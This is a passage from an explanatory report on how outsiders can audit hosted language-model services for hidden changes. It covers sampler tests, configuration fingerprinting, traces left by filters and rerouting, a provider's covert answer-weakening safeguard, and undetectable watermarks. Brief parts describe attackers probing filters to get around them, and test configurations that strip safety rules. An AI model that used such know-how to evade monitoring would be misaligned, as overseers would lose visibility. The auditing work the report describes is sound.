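In the three-token example, let K be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The reference samples at temperature 1, while the service secretly samples at 0.5. Two reference answers match 51 percent of the time, two service answers match 77 percent of the time, and a reference answer matches a service answer 61 percent of the time. The squared MMD is therefore 0.51 + 0.77 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.06. To test whether this could be chance, the auditor shuffles the pooled answers into two random groups hundreds of times, much as in the red-green watermark test, and rejects the null hypothesis if at most 5 percent of the shuffles give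 a value at least as high.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) object in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that this needs special prompts, which a dishonest provider could recognise and treat differently. Their test uses ordinary user questions and sends each to the service only once. The auditor also generates 100 answers to each question with the reference model.

Every answer then gets a score. At each position in the answer, the reference model ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely, and the test looks up the rank of the token that actually appears. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made up entirely of the likeliest tokens scores zero. Finally, the auditor calculates where the service's answer falls among the m reference answers:

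r = (number of lower scores + U × number of equal scores) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 30 of 100 reference answers score lower and none are tied, r is 0.30. When the service and the reference are the same, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the question.

To check this, the auditor sorts the values from all n questions and measures how far they are from evenly spaced points, using the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

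ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

In the three-token example, A has rank 1, B rank 2 and C rank 3. With many reference answers, r falls between 0 and 0.665 for an A, between 0.665 and 0.910 for a B, and above 0.910 for a C. At temperature 0.5, 87 percent of a service's values would fall in the first interval, and none would if the service could no longer output A, its most likely token.

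Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests with 100 requests each. Their test used 100 questions once each, and the MMD test used 10 questions ten times each. The table gives average power as the share of altered answers rises from zero to 100 percent. A test that flagged one service in 20 at random would score 0.05.

| Hidden change | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B stored in 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
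| Llama 3.2 3B stored in 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B stored in 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B stored in 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B stored in 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B stored in 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| System prompt that disables safety rules (six cases) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

Both tests easily detected a hidden system prompt, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit storage. The experiments in the table used the same decoding settings on both sides, so they don't measure how well either test would detect a change to the sampler.

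The researchers also ran both tests on live services. Two companies that hosted Llama 3.2 3B failed both tests in at least 94 percent of trials. Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service failed the MMD test every time but the rank-based test in only 19 percent of trials. The results differed because the service omitted the space at the start of each answer. The MMD test compared answers character by character, so the missing space shifted every later character by one place. When the researchers restored the space, the MMD failure rate fell to 21 percent.

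This is a rare case in which outsiders identified why a live service differed from its reference. The change happened after the model produced its logits, so it belongs to the decoding layer. The researchers could identify the cause because they could see the change in the text, undo it and rerun the test. Outsiders can't do that with a wrong temperature or a faulty top-k search.

The rank-based test needs the reference model's weights to compute the scores, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude. The MMD test needs only answers, so an auditor could use it to compare a closed model's current answers with its earlier ones.

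### Recognising a configuration from random sequences

Both of those tests give a yes-or-no result, but a regulator that has audited a service may want to know whether it still runs the configuration that passed the audit and, if not, which known configuration it runs instead. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in *FLIPS*. They define a configuration as the exact weights, the system prompt and the sampling settings. Two of the four researchers work at PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on digital regulation.

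The auditor asks the model for 500 symbols drawn at random from two tokens, for example "car" and "sun", and converts the answer into zeros and ones. FLIPS then computes 57 statistics. More than half come from a suite that the US standards agency NIST publishes for testing random number generators. Others include the longest run of the same symbol and how often a 1 follows each pattern of up to three bits. A classifier trained on 300 sequences from each known configuration estimates the probability that each configuration produced a new sequence. The auditor collects 32 sequences, adds the logarithms of these probabilities for each configuration, and picks the configuration with the highest total. The classifier chooses the model first, then one of that model's configurations.

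The method works because language models are poor at imitating coin flips. Richardeau and colleagues found that, for most pairs of tokens, one token was more than twice as likely as the other at over three quarters of the steps. The resulting pattern varied with the weights and the system prompt, and it also depends on temperature. If one token's logit is 2 higher than the other's, the less likely token appears 12 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 0.7 percent at temperature 0.4, so the lower temperature produces much longer runs of the likelier token.

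The researchers tested 237 configurations of 25 open models. They ran each model at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 without a system prompt, and at 1.0 with each of four system prompts. The other 37 configurations were 32 with quantized weights and five models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. FLIPS identified the right configuration 60.1 percent of the time with eight sequences, 76.6 percent with 32 and 82.6 percent with 64. LLMmap, an earlier method designed to recognise a model whatever its settings, reached at most 33.4 percent after the researchers retrained it for this task.

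Temperature was easier to identify than most other attributes. FLIPS got the temperature wrong 5 percent as often as random guessing would, and the system prompt 25 percent as often. It recognised 97.7 percent of cases at temperature 0.4 and 71.5 percent at 1.0. Two system prompts telling the model it was speaking with a conservative or a liberal person were the hardest to recognise, at 57.3 and 55.0 percent.

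Those figures assume that the service runs a configuration the auditor already knows. When the researchers withheld 23 configurations from the classifier, FLIPS flagged only 41.1 percent of the samples from them as unknown, and only 22.9 percent of its flags were correct. Out of every 1,000 samples, about 96 came from withheld configurations. FLIPS flagged about 40 of these and wrongly flagged about 130 samples from known configurations. In routine monitoring, where real changes are probably rarer, a larger share of the flags would be wrong. If one sample in 100 came from a new configuration and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 3 percent of flags would be correct.

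FLIPS failed here mainly because it matched each new configuration to a similar known one. In 90.9 percent of the samples from hidden configurations, the nearest known configuration differed in just one attribute, such as the temperature. An accidental fault in a service would often also change just one attribute of a known configuration.

The current results are much worse than those in the first version of the study, which reported 96.2 percent accuracy with eight sequences. A mistake in handling missing values had leaked the correct label into the test data, and without the leak the original method reached only 24.6 percent. The researchers then enlarged the training set, redesigned the classifier, and published the correction alongside the new results.

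The experiments also did not test changes to most of the sampler's settings. Every configuration used a top-k of 50, a top-p of 1, and no repetition penalty or token bias. Judging by the test's design, lowering top-p to 0.85 should change the sequences noticeably, because it would remove the less likely symbol whenever the other had a probability of at least 85 percent. Lowering top-k from 50 to 40 should have almost no effect, because both symbols would nearly always rank near the top. A hidden bias against any other word would leave the sequences of "car" and "sun" unchanged.

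### Why IRIS barely noticed temperature

IRIS also prompts models for random material, but in shorter pieces such as one digit, eight digits or 16 bits. When Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on eight answers from one of six Qwen3 models, IRIS identified the right model 99.8 percent of the time and FLIPS 99.9 percent.

IRIS could barely distinguish neighbouring temperatures. The researchers measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a batch of answers from the changed service looks less like the reference than a batch from the unchanged service does. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With eight answers per batch, the AUROC was about 0.58 for neighbouring temperatures in the normal range and no better than guessing for 1.5 against 2.0. It was about 0.99 for temperature 0 against any higher temperature, because greedy decoding repeats itself. Llama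 4, for example, returned the same 16 bits in all 80 answers.

The full audit, which used 80 answers, gave similar results. IRIS flagged 8 percent of services that had moved to a neighbouring temperature and 30 percent of those that had moved much further. It flagged 60 percent of services at temperature 0 and 78 percent of those running a different model. It also flagged 61 percent of services that had changed their reasoning effort, which is not a sampling setting.

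Zhang and colleagues' method is less sensitive to temperature changes than FLIPS, partly because the two have different purposes. FLIPS is trained to tell temperatures apart, using 300 sequences from each. Zhang and colleagues want to catch resellers who substitute a cheaper model. They argue that changing the temperature brings a reseller no extra profit, so an alarm about it would be a false alarm, and they present the low sensitivity as an advantage.

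FLIPS also had more data, with up to 16,000 symbols in its 32 sequences compared with 128 in eight 16-bit IRIS answers. The number of answers probably matters more than their length. FLIPS lost only about four percentage points of accuracy when the researchers cut every sequence to 100 symbols, and Zhang and colleagues found that asking for longer answers did not reliably improve their results. But FLIPS still identified 60 percent of configurations with eight sequences, so the number of requests can't be the whole explanation.

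The temperatures also differed. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature T, so the effect of a temperature change depends on the change in 1/T. For small changes, the evidence in each answer grows with the square of that change. FLIPS had to separate temperatures 0.4 and 0.6, between which 1/T changes by 0.83. Between 1.5 and 2.0, it changes by 0.17. All else being equal, the first pair gives 25 times as much evidence per answer as the second.

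In the three-token example, an auditor who accepts a 5 percent rate for each kind of error needs about 40 answers to tell temperature 0.5 from temperature 1, and about 2,200 to tell 0.9 from 1. Zhang and colleagues mixed Qwen3 8B answers at temperature 0.9 into a stream at temperature 1, and 256 answers were not enough to reach 95 percent power at any mixture they tried. An audit of ordinary size would probably miss a drop in temperature from 1 to 0.9, unless the auditor had log-probabilities or had trained a classifier on exactly that change.

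### Traces of the engine and the chip

A service's output can also change when the model and sampling settings stay the same. If a provider moves a model to a different chip, or from vLLM to another engine, small rounding differences alter the logits. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked one model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38 percent on one system, 50 percent on another and 56 percent on a third.

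The researchers built 30 systems from four engines, six implementations of attention (the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones) and three NVIDIA chips. They then trained classifiers to identify each component from the text of the answers. The prompts were meant to stress different parts of the computation. Some asked yes-or-no questions, some hid a number or a string of rare characters in a longer text, and others asked the model to repeat a sentence 100 times. The table gives accuracy averaged over three models.

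| Component | Random guess | Temperature 0 | Temperatures 0.3 to 0.9, same in training and test | Temperatures 0.3 to 0.9, different in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 25% | 100% | 76–80% | 38–49% |
| Attention | 17% | 100% | 46–71% | 30–38% |
| Chip | 33% | 100% | 58–78% | 34–42% |

The perfect scores at temperature 0 came from tests in which Wimbauer and colleagues kept every prompt at the same position in its batch, so the classifier only had to match answers it had already seen. When they tested on a batch size absent from the training data, accuracy ranged from 68 to 99 percent, depending on the model and the component.

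The last column matters more for an audit of decoding, because a classifier trained at the wrong temperature identified the chip little better than a guess. An auditor therefore needs to know the temperature to identify the hardware, and without knowing the hardware may mistake a new chip for a new sampler. In their tests on live services, Zhu and colleagues also ran the same weights on two kinds of NVIDIA chip. The MMD test flagged the pair as different in 8 to 14 percent of trials, against an intended 5 percent.

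Differences between providers raise the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues compared companies that serve the same open model through OpenRouter and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. They attribute this to quantization and low-level code. They also compared endpoints that advertised different numerical precision, but these belonged to different companies too, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. One of these endpoints, for the largest Qwen3 model in the comparison, returned only one or two different strings per 100 requests. Lower precision, a temperature near zero or a cache might cause that.

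### What an outside audit of Claude could have found

Most of these methods would not have helped someone auditing Claude in August 2025 much. The rank-based test needs the model's weights. Fingerprinting the inference system requires the auditor to build copies of the candidate systems, which Wimbauer and colleagues call infeasible for companies such as Anthropic. FLIPS and IRIS need only text, but the auditor would have had to collect answers before the faults began.

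Claude was also available through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and according to Anthropic neither decoding fault affected those platforms. Anthropic's customers didn't know this at the time, but they could have used either platform as a reference. An auditor who sent the same prompts to Anthropic's own API and Bedrock every day could have looked for a change after 25 August that appeared only on Anthropic's API. The auditor would have needed daily records from before that date, because the two services might always have differed slightly.

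A change on only one route would have been evidence against Anthropic having released new weights everywhere, but quantization, a different chip, a new system prompt or a sampler fault could still have caused it. Haiku 3.5 would have been the best model to watch, because it is the only one on which Anthropic confirmed the top-k bug, and the company lists no other fault for it. With Sonnet 4, the auditor would have measured the effects of several faults together. It's hard to estimate how many requests the audit would have needed, because Anthropic has not published how often either decoding fault altered an answer.

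Daily records could have shown fairly closely when the change happened, but to identify the cause, an auditor would also have needed to know what Anthropic did that day. Anthropic deployed one faulty change on 25 August and another within about a day, then altered its load balancing on 29 August. An auditor who traced the trouble to the last week of August would have had to choose between three deployments, none of which Anthropic announced until September.

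## Can output filters, refusals and rerouting be seen?

Providers add filters deliberately, so they can attach a notice to the response whenever a filter acts. Outsiders need statistics to detect the filter only if the provider leaves the notice out. By contrast, Anthropic couldn't warn customers about the August 2025 faults when they began, because it didn't yet know about them.

### Four actions and the traces they leave

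A provider can block an answer, cut it off, reroute the request to another model, or silently replace the answer, for example with deliberately weakened text.

| Action | What the customer receives | Traces the response can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | An error, an empty answer or a fixed message | Error code, stop reason, policy category, zero output tokens |
| Cutting off | The first part of an answer | Stop reason, an error in the middle of the stream, text that disappears from the screen |
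| Silent replacement | A complete answer, but not the one the model would have given | Possibly a delay, or a token count that doesn't fit the text |
| Rerouting | A complete answer from another model | Model name, separate token counts for each model, a delay |

The customer can directly observe the text and measure the delay. The provider supplies all other information, such as the stop reason and model name, so the customer has to rely on the provider to report it accurately.

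Token counts can reveal changes that the other response fields don't show. A sample response in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the same request as 535 input tokens for one model and 412 for another. The numbers may be invented for the example, but models that split text into tokens differently will have different counts for the same prompt. If a prompt's count has always been 535 and one day is 412, either the model has changed or the provider has changed what it sends to the model.

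### What the companies report

OpenAI's API has an error code for cybersecurity, `cyber_policy`, in addition to the stop reason "content_filter" described earlier. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the code can mean that OpenAI has temporarily suspended access to a model because earlier traffic looked suspicious. For customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, it can also mean that OpenAI objected to the current request. In a streamed answer, that error may arrive after some text has appeared.

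A user can't tell from the code alone whether access has been suspended or only one request was rejected. If an organisation doesn't label its individual users, a suspension can cover all of them, so one person may get errors because of a colleague's requests.

Delays are ambiguous for a similar reason. According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.6, extra safety checks can slow an answer, and the user sees "This content can't be shown" if the answer fails them. After a run of suspicious requests, the checks may temporarily apply to every request from the account, including unrelated ones. An auditor who tests the filter heavily could therefore slow their own later requests, which would no longer represent what other customers experience.

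Anthropic's safety classifiers are separate programs that look for prohibited content. When they block an answer, the API returns the stop reason "refusal" and names a policy area, such as cybersecurity, biology or the development of competing AI models. If they block it before the model writes anything, the answer is empty. The request still technically succeeds, so software that counts only errors will not detect the refusal.

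Google and Microsoft reported more detail in some respects. In 2025, Google's Gemini API had separate stop reasons for unsafe content, text too close to an existing source, and banned terms. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service gave prompts and answers a severity level for each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and indicated which category had triggered the filter. Azure customers could also choose to receive text immediately and the filter's result later, so an application might have to withdraw text the user had already read. Both companies may have changed these fields since.

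All of these fields go to the developer who sent the request. People using that developer's application see only what the developer chooses to display. The application might show a refusal as a generic error, or an answer from a substitute model with no notice of the substitution, even though the provider reported both accurately.

### The dispute over Codex

In February 2026, users of OpenAI's coding assistant Codex argued over whether this kind of reporting counted as notice. OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety* that automated monitors checked GPT-5.3-Codex use for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that the monitors might flag legitimate work.

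On the afternoon of 12 February, a customer noticed that Codex had become much slower and its answers felt different. The customer turned on logging and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field of a completed response. The customer called this silent routing in the forum post *Ask HN* (2026), and later added that it had happened again despite an identity check that was supposed to restore access.

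OpenAI promised on its page that API request logs would show which model responded. But only the latest test version of the Codex command-line tool then displayed a message about rerouting, and OpenAI expected to add the message to the other versions within days. A user in the developer forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* relayed a similar promise of notifications in every version.

Someone who knew where to look could have detected the switch, since OpenAI had a written policy and the response named the model that answered. But most people don't read logs while they work, and a customer who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex had no reason to check. It's unclear whether OpenAI had published its explanation before it first rerouted this customer.

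The slowdown prompted the investigation but was weak evidence on its own. Another user in the same forum thread had found GPT-5.3-Codex about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex, and wondered whether heavy demand at launch was the cause. The customer could confirm the substitution from the model field because OpenAI filled it in accurately. Without that field, the customer would have had to prove the substitution from the answers. This is difficult because related models respond similarly to many prompts (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*).

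OpenAI later gave users a choice when a GPT-5.6 request needs extra checks. Codex may offer to retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. On its help page, OpenAI promises that Codex will not silently switch models "through this control", but that promise doesn't cover other kinds of routing.

### How Claude passes a request to another model

Anthropic's Claude Fable models reroute some requests to other models, which the company calls fallback. The newest version, Fable 5.2, sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

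When this happens in Anthropic's own apps, users see a notice about the switch and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. If users turn fallback off, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything objectionable.

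On the API, fallback is off until the developer enables it. Once it is on, the response names the model that answered, and a marker shows which model declined, which one took over, and the policy area. A separate list gives the token counts for each attempt.

If the classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the text already sent stays in place and the second model continues from there, so one answer can contain text from both models. If the customer requested the answer all at once, Anthropic discards the unfinished part and the second model starts again. In that case, only the token counts show that the first model had started, because they still include the discarded output.

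The marker doesn't appear on every rerouted answer. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic can send later turns of the conversation directly to the second model. No model has declined those turns, so they carry no marker. If a ten-turn conversation first falls back on the third turn, Opus may write eight of the answers while the marker appears once. An auditor who counted only markers would miss seven rerouted answers that the model names would reveal.

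This can spoil a repeated-sampling test because Anthropic recognises the conversation by its content. If an auditor sends the same conversation many times with fallback on, they may get one refusal from Fable and then a long run of answers from Opus. They can avoid this by leaving fallback off or by discarding every answer that names another model.

Fallback can also distort a benchmark score. Suppose Fable refuses 10 of 100 questions and answers 80 of the rest correctly. Its score is 80 percent if refusals count as failures. If Opus answers the 10 refused questions and gets 6 right, the score rises to 86 percent, but it now measures the two models combined. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), guards against this by recording which model produced each answer.

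UK AISI's *Fallbacks* adds that Inspect's fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Azure, Inspect ignores the option and prints a warning. The same test could therefore score 86 percent on one route and 80 percent on another, even if Fable behaved identically on both. Refusals remain visible on Bedrock, where a sample response published by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, includes the stop reason and the policy area. Inspect renames the stop reason from "refusal", the term in Anthropic's documentation, to "content_filter" in its logs.

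### Telling a trained refusal from a filter

A model can also refuse without any filter, because developers train models to decline certain requests. If a filter replaces an answer with "I can't help with that", and the model would have written the same sentence itself, the customer can't tell from the text alone which of them produced it.

Anthropic has published two conflicting accounts of how its API separates classifier blocks from the model's own refusals. *Handle streaming refusals* lists "refusal" as the stop reason for classifier blocks and describes the model's own refusals as ordinary text responses. The guide to fallback billing says that both kinds produce the stop reason "refusal", and that a policy category, when present, identifies a classifier block. If the billing guide is right, a refusal with no category could have come from either source. The guide lists only three of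 the five current categories, so it may be out of date.

When the fields are missing or ambiguous, log-probabilities can help show where a refusal came from. Suppose a service reports raw log-probabilities from the original answer and gives "I" a 2 percent chance of being the first token. If ten independent answers all begin "I can't help with that", the chance of ordinary sampling producing this is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in a hundred quadrillion. A step after the model must have inserted the sentence. If the reported probability is 99.9 percent, the model itself was about to refuse, although a hidden system prompt might have caused it to.

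Fixed wording is weaker evidence of a filter. Filters often return the same sentence every time, but a well-trained model can too, especially at a low temperature. If the provider bills for 300 output tokens but returns a six-word refusal, this suggests that it discarded an answer, unless the model produces hidden reasoning that could account for the extra tokens.

Text that appears and then stops abruptly is more revealing. In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that it broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. The best known was "David Mayer", and another was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over ChatGPT's false claims about him. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it restored the name. Press reports said the names came through normally on OpenAI's API. This difference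 pointed to a filter in the app, as did the mid-sentence stops, because a model trained to avoid a name would more likely decline at the start or write around it.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offered an even better comparison because it publishes the weights of its models. In early 2025, its chatbot would begin to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, then delete the text and suggest another topic. Copies of the model running on other machines didn't delete anything, because deletion was a feature of DeepSeek's service. But they often refused to answer such questions or repeated the Chinese government's position. The service therefore had a filter on top of a model already trained to be evasive. An auditor who used only the chatbot could have seen the filter but would have struggled to tell how the model behaved without it.

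### One model with two sets of safeguards

Outsiders can't run Claude's weights, but Anthropic sells one model in two versions. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes Anthropic's September 2026 description of the two as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Fable is generally available, while Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, whose safeguards are designed to permit work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

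An auditor with access to both could send each the same prompts on the same day, with the same settings and fallback off. If Anthropic's description is accurate and Mythos answers a prompt that Fable refuses, the safeguards caused the refusal, not the weights. If both decline in ordinary text, the likely cause is training or a safeguard they share. For prompts that both answer, the test by Gao and colleagues could show whether the answers have the same distribution. A difference would suggest that Fable's safeguards do more than block requests, or that Anthropic serves the two versions differently in some other way.

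The auditor has to count the refusals in that comparison. Suppose Mythos gives a short answer to some prompt 80 percent of the time and a long one 20 percent, and Fable's filter blocks half of the long ones. In every 100 requests, Fable then delivers 80 short answers, 10 long ones and 10 refusals. If the auditor discarded the refusals, the share of short answers would appear to rise from 80 to 89 percent. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.67 would produce the same shift if each answer were a single token, so the auditor could mistake the filter for a change to the sampler.

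Few people can run this experiment. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, according to the technology site tbreak. Access has since widened. The newer pair, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), again shares one underlying model. Anthropic invites organisations to apply for Mythos through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Checking how Anthropic decodes text fits neither programme, so an independent auditor might need to work with an organisation that already has access. Outside evaluators, including UK AISI, tested the underlying model before release.

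Anyone with a Fable account can run a smaller test by taking harmless prompts that Fable passes to Opus 4.8 and comparing the answers with those Opus 4.8 gives when asked directly. If the answers differ, the model name in the response may be wrong, or Anthropic may add something to rerouted requests. The test should use only prompts that Fable declines before writing anything, because otherwise Opus would be continuing Fable's text.

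### The case for hiding a safeguard

Comparing Fable with Mythos can't reveal an intervention that applies to both. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that may have applied to both models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes the safeguard as applying to "Claude Fable/Mythos". If Fable received a request about developing advanced AI models, such as a question about the infrastructure for training them, it could give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Blocked questions on cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, were visibly rerouted to Opus 4.8.

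Anthropic disclosed the policy on page 13 of a 319-page safety document, but no individual response revealed it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. An auditor sending ordinary requests at random would need about 10,000 for a 95 percent chance of triggering the safeguard at least once, and would then have to recognise the weakened answer. A targeted audit would trigger it sooner but would need an unweakened answer for comparison. Neither Goldman nor Willison explains how Anthropic weakened the answers, so the safeguard may have changed the prompt, the logits or the model itself.

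AI researchers protested within hours. Some feared that the policy would invalidate academic tests of the model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason.

In the statement Willison quotes, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust, and that takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could target a narrower set of requests, which let the company release the model quickly with few false positives. The worry about probing is reasonable, because an attacker can learn from each notice whether the filter acted on a particular request. Many such results give a rough picture of what the filter catches, and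 auditors learn about a sampler in much the same way.

A provider can disclose that it acted on a request without revealing what triggered the action. Anthropic's API now gives a broad category and a general explanation for a refusal. If a user submits a 50-page document and gets a refusal marked "cyber", the notice doesn't identify the sentence responsible or how close the rest came to triggering one. Each notice still leaks some information, but a provider can make that information expensive to collect. Anthropic charges for certain refusals even when the model has written nothing, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It also monitors use of its newest models for patterns of misuse across many requests.

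Hiding a safeguard also makes its mistakes harder to find. The day after Fable 5's release, the *Understanding AI* writer asked it "What is protein?" and saw that it had switched to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. If the biology filter had been hidden, the writer would have received a worse answer and might have blamed the model. Anthropic claimed that its hidden safeguard produced very few false positives, but nobody outside the company could check, because the people affected couldn't know they should complain. Anthropic itself concluded that hiding the safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff".

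The company has since applied a restriction in the same area during training, by limiting how much Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 improved at some tasks that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language model architectures. Anthropic says the two models perform about as well on these tasks as Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security. If someone asks for such help and gets a mediocre answer, the API response won't show that a restriction was applied, because the answer is the best the model can do.

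## What can stay hidden however carefully an auditor queries?

AI researchers learned about Fable 5's hidden safeguard because Anthropic had disclosed the policy. Otherwise, someone would have had to find it by sending requests, and the search could have failed for three reasons. The intervention might happen too rarely for an auditor to encounter. It might be impossible to detect in any reasonable time without a secret key. Or the provider might treat the auditor differently from other customers. Sending more requests helps detect a rare intervention but not a well-designed cryptographic one. It can also make it easier for the provider to recognise the auditor and treat them differently.

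### Interventions too rare to find

Suppose an intervention affects a fraction f of the prompts an auditor might send. The chance that n independent prompts all miss it is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If an intervention affects 1 in 10,000 of an auditor's prompts, a set of 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90 percent of the time. The auditor needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At the same rate on real traffic, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would alter 10,000 answers a day.

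Sending 30,000 short requests would cost about $10 at the prices Gloaguen and colleagues used for their watermark tests. Recognising an altered answer is harder. A stray Thai character is obvious, but telling temperature 0.5 from temperature 1 in the three-token example took about 40 answers to one prompt, with a 5 percent rate of each kind of error. Over 30,000 prompts, that error rate would produce about 1,500 false alarms. A threshold strict enough to avoid them requires about four times as many answers per prompt, or nearly five million requests in total. The auditor could reduce this to about 1.5 million by sending 40 requests per prompt and retesting only the prompts that look suspicious.

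If an auditor sends 30,000 prompts without an encounter, and would have recognised one, they can be 95 percent confident that f is below 1 in 10,000. But this bound applies to the auditor's prompts, and customers may send very different ones.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, works out what that difference costs. One of the examples is a self-driving car whose tests include little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. Write ε for the share of test cases that trigger some behaviour, δ for the share in real use, and L for the extra harm when it happens. After m random tests, the average error of any estimate of the harm in real use is, in the worst case, at least

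(δL / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

For example, let ε be 1 in 10,000 and m be 1,000, and suppose the intervention affects half of one customer group's requests. If each altered answer counts as a harm of 1, the bound is 0.11, so any estimate of the share of altered answers could be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average. The auditor has probably seen only answers that an honest service would also have given.

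Srivastava also shows that choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help if the affected prompts are scattered at random. Each new prompt has the same chance ε of being affected, so the probability that m prompts include an affected one is at most mε.

Real rules are usually less random than that. Random ordinary prompts would hardly ever have mentioned Brian Hood, the mayor whose name made ChatGPT stop, but one question about him was enough to trigger the rule. An auditor could list 1,000 sensitive topics and ask three questions about each. Those 3,000 requests would trigger any rule that covers every question on a listed topic, even if the topic makes up only 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests.

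Lists work less well when a rule has several conditions. With 1,000 topics, 200 countries and three types of customer, there are 600,000 combinations to try. There are also some conditions an auditor can't meet. If a rule applies only to companies with a certain contract, f is zero for an auditor without one, and no number of prompts will reveal the rule.

### Watermarks that no efficient test can detect

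The watermark tests described earlier check for repeated patterns, such as a digit that always makes the same fruit more likely. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) proves that a provider can add a watermark without leaving any pattern that an efficient test could find.

In their definition, an auditor can query two services. One is the ordinary model. The other is either the same model again or a watermarked version with a random secret key. The auditor may send any prompts to both, choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers, and then guess whether the second service has a watermark. Write D for the auditor's procedure and let it output 1 for "watermarked". The watermark is undetectable if every efficient D satisfies

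|P(D outputs 1 with the watermark) − P(D outputs 1 without it)| ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ measures the length of the key. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in λ, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in λ. This auditor has a perfect reference, which real auditors of closed models lack. The definition even allows the auditor to have a full copy of the model, so accurate log-probabilities wouldn't help either.

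The theorem states that such a watermark exists for any language model if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on them. Someone with the key almost never mistakes unrelated text for watermarked text, and almost always recognises a watermarked answer if its *empirical entropy* is at least on the order of λ√L, where L is the answer's length in bits.

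Empirical entropy is −log₂ of an answer's probability, or roughly the number of random bits the sampler used to produce it. In the three-token example, producing an A takes 0.6 bits and a C takes 3.5. An answer the model always gives takes zero bits.

The paper's simplest construction shows why entropy matters. The provider uses the key to assign every possible answer a pseudorandom code of b bits, then draws answers from the model until it gets one whose code is all zeros. The codes are unrelated to the answers' content, so without the key the result looks like an ordinary draw. Someone with the key recomputes the code and checks that it is all zeros. With b = 10, about one unrelated text in 1,000 would pass by chance.

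Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and only "yes" has the right code. The service would always answer "yes", and an auditor would notice after a few repeats. The construction therefore leaves low-entropy answers unmarked. Christ and colleagues explain in the paper's 2024 version that every undetectable watermark must do this, because such answers appear so often that an auditor would notice a change in their probabilities.

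With b = 10, this method draws about 1,000 answers for each one it returns. The main construction avoids that by marking the text during generation. It treats the text as a string of bits, about 17 for each GPT-4 token. For each bit, it outputs a 1 if a number u, between 0 and 1, is no larger than the model's probability of a 1. If u were truly random, this would be ordinary sampling, but the provider computes u from the secret key, the bit's position and the opening of the answer.

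The service samples the opening normally, without a watermark, until the opening's empirical entropy reaches λ, so two answers almost never share an opening. If λ is 128, the chance that any two of a billion answers share one is below 1 in 10²⁰.

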